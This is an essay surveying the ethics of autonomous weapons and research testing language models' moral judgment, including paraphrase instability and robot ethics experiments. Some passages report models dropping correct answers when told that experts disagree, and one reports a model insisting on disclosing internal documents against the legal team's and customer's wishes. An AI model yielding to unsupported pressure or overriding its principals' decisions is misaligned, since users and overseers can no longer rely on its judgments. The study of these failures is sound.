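One is about sensors. They wrote that cameras, lasers and infrared detectors can establish that something is a human being but not much else. British teenagers were beating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. This point is plainly empirical, and better sensors and software could answer it.

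They call the lack of a usable definition a more basic problem. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I in essence defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. A programmer can't turn either into a recognition algorithm. This conceptual objection would be decisive if the programmer had to write the definition, but software now recognises cats very well although nobody has written down what a cat looks like. The comparison is limited because being a civilian doesn't depend on appearance. An armed shepherd differs from a fighter out of uniform in what he is doing and why.

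Working that out takes common sense. Sharkey and Suchman predicted that robots might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years, but that human-level discrimination might prove computationally intractable. They added that no research results suggested otherwise. Their forecast is also an empirical claim, and part of it now looks too pessimistic, since AI systems can describe what the people in a photograph seem to be doing. It is much harder to know whether a weapon could do this through smoke, from a moving aircraft, and with people trying to fool it, but testing could in principle answer that question.

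They also divide proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to limit the damage once someone has decided to attack, by choosing a suitable munition and aiming it well. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, given the likely harm to civilians and the military gain. A strike might even set back the attacker's aims by turning local people against them. Better prediction would help in assessing that risk, but there would still be no agreement on how many civilian lives a given military advantage is worth.

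Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks driverless cars face the same difficulty as autonomous weapons, and accuses philosophers of a double standard. City traffic has many unwritten rules. A car has to understand a police officer who is directing traffic in place of the lights, cope with pedestrians who appear where they shouldn't, and decide whether to exceed the speed limit slightly when everyone else does. Dombrovszki doubts that this is any easier than telling uniformed, armed combatants from civilians. That is probably right, but identifying uniformed combatants is the easier part of the weapon's task. Dombrovszki grants that deception is normal on a battlefield, but answers that everyone there has an interest in a clear distinction between civilians and combatants. Fighters who leave off their uniforms to hide among civilians have the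 opposite interest, and driverless cars rarely face such deliberate deception from pedestrians. A robot vacuum needs less common sense than either machine, because people's intentions rarely matter to its task.

*A case for "killer robots"* reports a proposal by Burri (2018) that a weapon need only recognise some conditions that are sufficient to make an attack permissible, rather than judge every case. It would hold fire in all other cases, and a conscientious commander would send it only where it could recognise those conditions. This seems to be the best reply to both Sharkey and the argument about codes, because a short list of permissible attacks is much easier to write than a complete morality. Submarines in a war zone are a plausible target for such a list, as very few of them carry civilians.

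It is hard to make sure that the conditions are sufficient. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles an area searching for enemy radar, checks each radar signal against a database and attacks if the signal isn't friendly. Sharkey and Suchman point out that it cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a hospital. A warship may stop being a lawful target once damage leaves its crew fighting only to stay afloat, but its radar profile may not change. Being an enemy radar or an enemy warship is therefore not quite sufficient to make something a lawful target, and someone has to find out how often the things that meet these conditions are not lawful targets.

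### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even if engineers solved all these problems and built a weapon that never attacked the wrong person, it would still be wrong to use it. Just war theory requires a state to go to war with the right intention as well as a just cause. They extend the requirement of right intention to each act in the war, so that whoever makes life-and-death decisions must make them for the right reasons. A machine doesn't act for moral reasons, so its killings don't meet this requirement even when the targets are lawful.

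Purves, Jenkins and Strawser illustrate this with an example that Dombrovszki quotes. While his country is defending itself against an invasion, a sociopath joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in harming people, but he doesn't see harm as a reason against doing anything. He follows the rules of distinction and proportionality, though not for moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, and the three conclude that people should be just as uneasy about an autonomous weapon.

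Part of this unease may be about accuracy. A real man of this kind would be frightening because nobody could be sure what he would do when an order was unclear or no one was watching. The example stipulates that he follows the rules, but readers may still distrust him. If so, a weapon with a long and well-tested record of lawful conduct should trouble them less than he does. Some people would still object to both, and accuracy would not answer their objection.

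A program that imitates moral feeling would not satisfy the requirement either. Besides the ethical governor, Arkin has proposed giving a robot "guilt", a single number that rises when people tell the robot about a violation. Once the number exceeds a set maximum, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat and note that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. It might still be a useful safety device.

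Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and misreads the field, and so attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine that does not act for moral reasons attacks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 200 wrongful attacks and the machine makes 50, so anyone who prefers the soldier because of his motives must think those motives are worth 150 more wrongful attacks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser count the lack of moral reasons strongly against such weapons, but say that a large enough moral improvement over soldiers could outweigh it.

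Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept a similar result for landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone. If engineers gave it sensors and software so that it exploded only under soldiers, it would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, and would face an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. Yet villagers who have to walk across the field would surely want the upgrade. They reply that we must weigh the new objection against the lives saved, which is sensible but makes accuracy central again.

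*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (Young, 2022) argues that sending a machine is morally better than sending real soldiers, though not ideal ones, because a machine can't act for the wrong reasons. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some kill out of hatred or revenge. Dombrovszki adds that armies want weapons without a moral sense because such weapons follow orders precisely, and thinks it may be enough if the commander who gives the order has the right intention. Relying on the commander's intention works well for a weapon sent after one ship. It works less well for a weapon that a commander releases over a large area for a week, since the commander then has only a general intention and no view about most of the people the weapon will encounter.

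The argument against autonomous weapons might also rule out driverless cars, which sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions and don't act for moral reasons any more than weapons do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that cars exist for peaceful purposes and would make such decisions only rarely. Dombrovszki objects that frequency is a poor test unless they can say how many lethal decisions are too many, and that killing lawful combatants shouldn't count against a weapon. The difference in purpose seems more important. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also say they would not be greatly concerned if their argument ruled out cars, because any machine that decides about life and death ought to meet a high bar. The argument doesn't apply to a robot vacuum as long as it makes no such decisions.

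### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers deliberately and for its own reasons, not because of a targeting error. If a person had done this, they would be tried for war crimes. Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it, and considers each candidate.

The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also do things that they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer is a more natural choice, since armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Sparrow argues that the machine itself could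 be punished only if it could suffer, and in a way that people would find morally compelling. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, out of respect for the enemy and because grieving relatives are owed an answer. Using a weapon is therefore wrong if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons, and that this problem arises only as machines become more autonomous. The objection would then apply even to accurate weapons. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, and the child would still be unable to bear responsibility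 for the death. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of wrongful deaths, but nobody could fairly be held responsible for those that remained.

The comparison with child soldiers may work against Sparrow, however. Simpson and Müller use the example of the Lord's Resistance Army, which has abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Joseph Kony, who leads the group, and the adults under him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. People who hand a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it are negligent, and therefore responsible for what happens. Giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home is a milder example. A commander who releases a weapon that is nearly but not quite competent would be responsible in the same way.

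*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that weapons of the near future will not be like the aircraft in Sparrow's story. They take their goals from people and operate within narrow limits, so they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* likewise argues that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by such weapons. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (The Gradient) considers holding the robot itself responsible, the option Sparrow found least plausible. It argues that because robots are certain to make mistakes, engineers should build military robots that can interpret and respond to human blame. Responding to blame could help a robot improve, but it's hard to imagine that satisfying a victim's family.

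Simpson and Müller do find a different gap, in which harm occurs but nobody is to blame. Engineers design a bridge to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must have. If the bridge collapses, a driver is to blame if he took a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five tons, and the builder is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete. But nobody is to blame if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood that it wasn't required to withstand. Likewise, if a weapon's tolerance level allowed it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death, provided everyone had done their job.

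How could anyone justify such a rule to the civilian? Simpson and Müller use examples in which 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 40.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people, and halve it for the other 10 million | 10 |

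A policy that raises the risk fivefold for one million people can save more lives than one that halves everyone's risk, but it does so at that million's expense. A policy that removes the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it leaves everyone better off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be like the second policy. The side using them takes its soldiers out of danger, and the enemy's civilians also benefit if the machines kill fewer of them than human troops would. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the risk to civilians be lower than with an all-human army and as low as technology allows.

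On this view, accuracy nearly settles the matter, but the comparison assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If leaders fight more readily when their own soldiers are safe, civilians may be worse off overall. A weapon that halved the risk to civilians in each operation would still raise their total risk by half if it led to three times as many operations. Dombrovszki replies that every great advance in military technology since gunpowder has raised this worry. That is a fair answer to critics who single out autonomous weapons, but it doesn't reduce the risk to civilians.

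Driverless cars also have a responsibility gap. Dombrovszki notes that philosophers argue over whether the manufacturer or the owner should answer for a fatal crash, and that they mostly treat this as a problem to solve, whereas with weapons they tend to treat it as grounds for a ban. Sparrow's requirement comes from the ethics of war, so it doesn't automatically apply to cars. Victims of a crash or their families still want someone to answer for it, but compensation can go further toward satisfying them when nobody intended to kill. For minor damage, such as a vase broken by a robot vacuum, a refund is usually enough.

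### Respect for the person killed

In 2016 Sparrow made another argument, which would apply even if the weapon were accurate and someone were responsible for it. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, people must treat an enemy as a person. On this view, a soldier who decides that someone is a lawful target at least considers whether that person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have considered the person.

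Sparrow anticipates the reply that the officer who launched the weapon made the decision. That officer doesn't know who will be killed, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow therefore falls back on the argument that using an autonomous weapon expresses contempt for human beings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows such contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow takes widespread public revulsion at killer robots as evidence that sending one expresses it. He admits that because conventions can change, the case is weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

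Jenkins and Purves reply that autonomous weapons do not really differ here from other weapons that people already accept. If an army could permissibly send soldiers but would kill fewer civilians by sending machines, they think that sending the machines is compatible with respect. This is persuasive for the civilians, since it would be odd if respecting them required a choice that killed more of them. It is less persuasive for the enemy soldiers, who are the intended targets and may gain nothing from the machine's accuracy. Purves and Jenkins have since looked for the source of the discomfort about those soldiers, and in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, they develop a version of the objection based on a kind of contract between human combatants.

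Accuracy cannot fully answer an objection about what a killing expresses, although a long record of sparing civilians might change what people think it expresses. This objection also separates the weapon from the driverless car and the vacuum more clearly than the other arguments do, because the car may kill a pedestrian and the vacuum may hurt a cat, but their owners did not send them out to do it.

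## Question tests of moral judgment in language models

The cheapest way to test a machine's moral judgment is to ask it questions. A researcher describes a situation to a language model, makes it choose a verdict, and compares the verdict with what people said about the same situation. Researchers have run many of these tests because they harm no one and a thousand cases cost little more than ten. The tests bear on autonomous machines because a language model could make such a machine's moral decisions, based on other software's description of the scene.

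### How a written test works

A tester might describe a sentry robot guarding a camp at night as a man walks towards the gate with a rifle on his back and both hands raised, then ask whether the robot should fire, yes or no. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count. They also require the model to make a decision, as a real sentry must, rather than only list considerations on both sides.

The tester then compares the verdict with a reference answer, which usually comes from a majority of ordinary people and sometimes from philosophers. Because people disagree about what makes a moral judgment correct, a high score only means agreement with whoever supplied the reference. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Careful testers therefore ask each question several times.

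Two projects from the early 2020s set the pattern for later work. ETHICS, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains short cases about justice, duty, virtue and everyday morality, each labeled with the answer counted as right. Delphi was a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on crowdworkers' moral judgments. According to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), Albrecht and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could beat people on ethics datasets and still make basic moral mistakes that people rarely make, and that rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts.

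### Agreement with people

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about driverless cars that cannot avoid killing someone. Participants from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom such a car should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 configurations of language models on the same kind of dilemma. The models ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

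Takemoto generated 10,000 dilemmas by varying nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, social status and fitness, how many there were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. For each factor, he calculated how much changing it alone altered the model's choices. If a model spares a pedestrian 40% of the time when she is old and 70% of the time when she is young, the effect of age is 0.3. Nine such numbers make up the model's profile, and the human participants have a profile too. The distance between the two is

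D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where the m's are the model's nine effects and the h's are the human ones. A model with a distance of zero would weigh every factor exactly as the participants did on average.

Larger models came closer to people's judgments, with the distance D proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the model's size. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to people's judgments, especially among the small models. A model's release date made no difference once Takemoto had allowed for its size, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 and 2025.

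This is a measure of agreement, and Takemoto cautions that the target is an average preference, mostly of people in Western countries, and not a universal moral standard. For example, participants tended to spare people of high status over people of low status, so a model that ignored status would be further from the human profile, although many people would think it fairer.

The averages also don't show whether a model agrees with people on individual cases. A model could favour the young by the same overall margin as people do, but in quite different cases. And a distance in nine dimensions can't be converted into an error rate, which anyone setting a decision threshold would need.

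In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish two tasks that tests of this sort tend to treat as one. The first is predicting how a population's answers to a moral question would divide. The second is applying a moral principle to the facts of a case and reaching the verdict that follows. A model can do one without being able to do the other. Two people may care equally about harm, for instance, and still disagree about whether harming one person to save five is permissible. A weapon needs to be able to apply a principle, because the rule of distinction protects a surrendering soldier even if most people in the attacking country would approve of shooting him.

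### Finding what matters in a case

A Moral Machine dilemma lists exactly which facts the model should consider. Kilov and colleagues suspected that this spares the model the hardest part of moral judgment, which is picking out the relevant facts. They divided moral judgment into five tasks: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what else it would help to know. Six models and a group of lay people did all five tasks for 12 cases from published collections. Another 590 people then picked the better answer from pairs of these responses.

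No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. A second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant facts left among irrelevant ones. In this experiment, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts.

The change was real but moderate. The worst result, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that it would win about 41% of comparisons with the lay answers, while GPT-4o's lead in the first experiment implied about 58%. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case, which made people harder to beat.

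More surprisingly, the assessors rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people. Philosophers may have no special skill at judging everyday dilemmas, or the assessors may have failed to recognise it. If they did fail, their preferences are also a poor measure of the models' moral judgment.

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since helped to make the optimistic case. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 68% to 72% of the checklist points when they wrote free-form analyses. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists, not essays. When the models were also asked to write checklists, they covered 84% to 89% of the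 philosophers' points.

On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. Of the human checklist entries, 44% broke the benchmark's rule that entries should be general, and rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models are significantly better at moral reasoning than people had believed.

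They make a good case that the marking partly caused the low scores, but their own measure seems too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points with its checklist, only eight percentage points behind the best model. Its free analyses covered just 54%. A long list will include most of the important points even if the model can't tell them from trivial ones. Listing considerations also doesn't test whether a model can make a decision, such as whether a sentry robot should fire at the man at the gate.

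### The same case in different words

Testers can measure the stability of a model's moral judgments without the standard of correctness they would need to measure accuracy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests stability using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each dilemma. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

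Another model then rewrote every dilemma in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, either to a first-person account without the forum's jargon or to a third-person story about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive detail, such as that all the narrator's friends agreed with him. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten dilemmas.

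Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked. In one variant, they asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. In another, they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put instructions for the whole conversation. In a third, they gave the dilemma with no instructions.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
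| Nothing (cases where three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Surface details | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

Surface edits changed verdicts no more often than asking the same question again. Changing the point of view altered about a quarter of the verdicts, with 27.3% changing in the third-person version and 21.3% in the first-person version. Of all the verdicts that changed when the story changed, 58% switched between blaming and clearing the narrator.

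One narrator's girlfriend suffered from anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, he tried to talk her out of it, which upset her. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. Three of the four blamed him after the persuasive rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong.

How the question was asked affected the verdicts at least as much as the story did. In a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten dilemmas, the structured ways of asking produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Without instructions, the models mostly offered sympathy and advice, and the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. This comparison is rough because two people who sorted the free answers into the five categories agreed only 66% of the time. Models built to reason at length were not much steadier,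 changing 19.4% of their verdicts.

These figures also limit how accurate the models can be. If two versions of a case describe the same facts and only one verdict is right, a model that gives them different verdicts must be wrong about at least one. If this happens in a fraction f of cases, the model's average error rate across both versions is at least f/2. With f at 24.3%, the models would be wrong at least 12% of the time, whatever the right verdicts were.

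The limit doesn't hold where more than one verdict is acceptable, which was probably true of many of the unstable cases. Models changed their verdicts 54% of the time when they had originally blamed no one, compared with 8.9% when they had blamed the other party. The 1,200 dilemmas contained equal numbers of each verdict, so unstable cases were more common among them than on the forum. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also admit that changing the point of view can subtly change how intentional an act seems, which may matter morally. Verdicts that change even 8.9% of the time would hardly be acceptable in a weapon, though judging a quarrel about tea may be harder than judging whether to shoot a man with his hands up.

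The four models date from around early 2025, but models from 2026 show a similar weakness. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by giving each a written role in three invented workplaces. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene at once, but its instructions are to wait for a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario with identical facts, combined them with five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times.

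At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one difference of more than 50 points. A model's steadiness in one scenario was a poor predictor of its steadiness in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a scenario about a bank's privacy policy. The models also responded to what mattered, since raising the stakes usually moved their choices steadily in one direction or did not change them.

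Both choices in these scenarios were defensible, so a change of verdict was not necessarily a mistake. But the researchers also wrote versions with a clear answer, in which everyone affected wanted the same thing and the people in charge had allowed it. In these versions of the bank scenario, GPT-5.4 always chose correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so about seven times in ten. Sonnet favored openness so strongly that it insisted on giving a customer details from internal documents, even though the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Three scenarios are far too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues say, and there are newer models now, but the results do show that a test with a single wording can be badly misleading.

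The order of the options can matter too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral wrongs and asked which was worse. They give the example of a model choosing between three military targets. Attacking the first would distress civilian onlookers, the second would damage an ally's tanks, and the third would destroy a religious site. If the model rates distress as worse than damaged tanks, damaged tanks as worse than the ruined site, and the ruined site as worse than distress, no ranking of wrongs can explain its choices.

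Wasson and colleagues looked for such rankings in 30 sets of choices, six for each model. In 26 of them, presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed either the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. GPT-5.2 was affected least, with three of its six sets unchanged. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them perform worse than they would in use.

When the researchers averaged all of a model's answers, the disorder disappeared, and four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the individual sets. Takemoto's profiles are also averages over thousands of choices, so a model could move closer to the human profile without becoming more reliable in individual cases.

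### Pressure from other people, and practice in arguing

Even when an autonomous machine has no operator, people may talk to it, and some will want to change its judgment. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added a claim, without evidence, that experts or most people favoured one answer. This was sometimes the answer marked correct in the benchmark and sometimes the other one.

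On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when given a helpful claim and dropped 32% of their right answers when given a misleading one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't distinguish good moral advice from bad.

A simpler explanation is that the models' answers to the moral questions were unrelated to the benchmark's labels. Before any pressure, the models chose the benchmark's answer 50.3% of the time, about what random guessing would give. GPT-4o, which did best on the factual questions, chose it 48.6% of the time. A model whose answers are unrelated to the labels can't use those answers to tell a helpful push from a misleading one, so equal rates are to be expected. Scores this low might also mean that something went wrong when the researchers converted the cases from ETHICS into two-option questions.

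How often the models gave up their answers is harder to dismiss. When given a misleading claim, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of the moral answers that the benchmark counted as correct, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average rate from 37% to 51%. Telling them to judge independently lowered it to 16%, but they then ignored helpful claims almost as often as misleading ones. These models are old or small, but a sentry robot that changes its verdict because a stranger says that experts agree with him would be easy to fool.

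If instability is a problem, developers could try to remove it through training. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried something similar at Google DeepMind, but rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself. They took dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write several competing arguments about each. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it preferred. They hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

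Training made the model more consistent. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the original model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas from another collection, but only 6.6% of the trained model's. Its advice also became much more direct. But its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It accepted a user's slanted framing of a situation slightly more often, and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, even when it was given the same quarrel from both sides.

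The loss was only three points in one small model, and finding the moral of a fable is very different from deciding whether to shoot. The logic behind the result is still sound. Comparing two answers can show that something is wrong if they disagree, but it can't prove that either is right, since even a robot that fired at everyone would be perfectly consistent. Buyers should also be wary of a developer who offers more consistent verdicts as evidence of better ones, because training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment.

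### When reasons and choices come apart

A model might get a perfect score for the wrong reasons. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Libert and colleagues explain that this distinction leads to what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

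A model that has only learned which words usually go with mercy could score as high on a test as a model that judges competently. That would be good enough if the machine met only cases like those in the test, but it may fail in other cases. For example, a weapon that has learned to spare only people with white flags may attack someone who surrenders in another way.

Testers can partly distinguish competent moral judgment from a facsimile of it by changing one thing at a time. A change in wording should not change the verdict, but a change in a morally important fact sometimes should. The models that Libert and colleagues tested responded to both the stakes and the phrasing, so by this measure they were neither pure facsimiles nor competent judges.

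A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of its moral judgment than they seem. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other models graded the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the answers were placed in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. The grades hardly varied between dilemmas or between large and small models, which suggests that the models had learned to talk about ethics in lofty terms and did so regardless of the dilemma.

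In most models, the reasons broadly matched the chosen action. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers placed at a lower stage, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. This measure is questionable because Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their choices. Someone can steal the drug, or refuse to, for reasons at almost any stage.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from a medical case. Two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while the other drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. The researchers asked 19 model configurations whether the second patient was responsible for that behaviour, and compared the answers with those from an earlier study of people. On a five-point scale, the models averaged 4.43 and the people 4.42.

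One study asked people and language models which patient should get a kidney. Most people chose the patient without the bad habits. The models' answers overwhelmingly favoured choosing at random, on the grounds that allocating the kidney by past behaviour would be unfair. Letting the models reason for longer, if anything, widened the gap between their answers and people's.

The models did not contradict themselves, since one can hold a man responsible for his drinking and still think he shouldn't be denied a kidney for it, and some readers will prefer the models' answer. But nobody could have predicted the allocation from the ratings. Kierans and colleagues mention a similar mismatch, in which models answered a questionnaire about abstract values consistently and judged concrete wrongs consistently, but the two sets of answers conflicted. Leaving out the instructions in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's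 study had a comparable effect, as models that blamed many narrators when told to judge blamed far fewer when they were only shown the story.

A weapons buyer who wants to know whether a model will hold fire should test it by putting it in a sentry's position and making it choose, rather than asking it whether shooting prisoners is wrong. Even then, the model only gives a written answer. The models in Hosseini and colleagues' study did not allocate real kidneys, and a model that writes "hold fire" in a test may be part of a machine that does something else.

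### What a written case leaves out

According to Kilov and colleagues, writers who turn an event into a test case keep the details that are clearly morally important and cut the rest. They use words such as "steal" or "save", which reveal what is at stake, and they end with a question, which shows that there is a decision to make. Readers also assume, as they would in conversation, that every detail the writer mentions matters.

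The written question about the man at the gate had all these advantages. It described him as having a rifle on his back and his hands up. A robot's camera records a dark shape moving against a slightly less dark background, and software has to work out that the shape is a man, that the long object is a rifle and not a hoe, and that the two pale patches are his hands. A mistake about any of these could make the verdict wrong, even if the model had scored well on the written version.

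Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a 2025 test by Rezaei and colleagues that replaces text with video filmed from the point of view of someone taking part in a scene. Models that could handle both images and language were then far worse than people at understanding which norms applied, a weakness that a good score on written cases would not have revealed. The models have improved since.

A designer could have one program describe the scene and a language model judge the description. The effects of wording would then become a practical danger, because the first program would choose the words. It might report "a man approaching with a rifle" one night and "an armed person advancing" the next, even though the two men had done the same thing. The evidence from Libert and colleagues suggests that the model's verdict could depend on which phrase it received.

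Written tests also contain an unrepresentative mix of cases. Every scenario in the Moral Machine involves a death, and half the answers in Kim and Flanigan's questions were "A". Most people who come to a sentry's gate are harmless, so a score from a balanced test is a poor guide to how well a machine would judge them, as is any other overall accuracy figure.

Finally, the writer of a test case has already chosen the facts, whereas the robot has to decide what to check and when it has enough information to act. What it learns may depend on whether it waits, switches on a light or calls out. A robot that judges written cases of surrender correctly may still shoot the man if it never looks at his hands.

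## Experiments in which robots and simulated commanders choose what to do

When a machine acts, each action changes what it has to judge next, unlike in a written test, which ends with the machine's answer. In most experiments with acting machines, the experimenters still do part of the judging, usually the recognition step, so the results apply only to the steps the machine performs itself.

### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

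An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up beetles along with crumbs. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) designed one that would spare ladybirds, which many people like and which eat the aphids on their plants.

The design is a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action. The robot checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. Suction is no danger to a cat, which is too big for the nozzle, but the vacuum has to stop for a ladybird and may alert the owner. Bendel added numbered notes to the branches to give the reasons for them, which could be moral, commercial or related to safe operation.

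Recognising a ladybird takes the robot vacuum more work than deciding what to do about it. Bendel suggests colour sensors to detect red or yellow, a program to measure the spots, and another to identify the whole animal. The vacuum should combine these methods because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

Bendel judges correctness by the owner's morality. The decision tree lets the vacuum suck up spiders and flies, which Bendel admits conflicts with the animal-friendly idea, but manufacturers could sell different versions to people with different views. This standard is easy to test against, since a tester can ask the owner. It suits a vacuum because hardly anyone else has a stake in the beetles on the owner's floor, but if a weapon's owner set the standard, every killing the owner approved of would count as accurate.

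In 2017 LADYBIRD was still a design that Bendel wanted students to turn into a prototype, so it had no error rate. Its moral rules fit into a few branches of a decision tree, and a working version would probably make most of its mistakes in telling ladybirds from bits of pizza.

### Robots that rescue other robots

In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu put a moral rule into a mobile robot. The robot had to cross a small arena with a hole in it. Other robots, which could not detect the hole, stood in for people.

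The first robot carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* explains that such a simulator can predict the results of about 30 possible next actions every half second. It blocks actions with bad predicted results rather than steering the robot. If a stand-in would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot protected itself. Otherwise, it chose the best action for the stand-in, even at some risk to itself.

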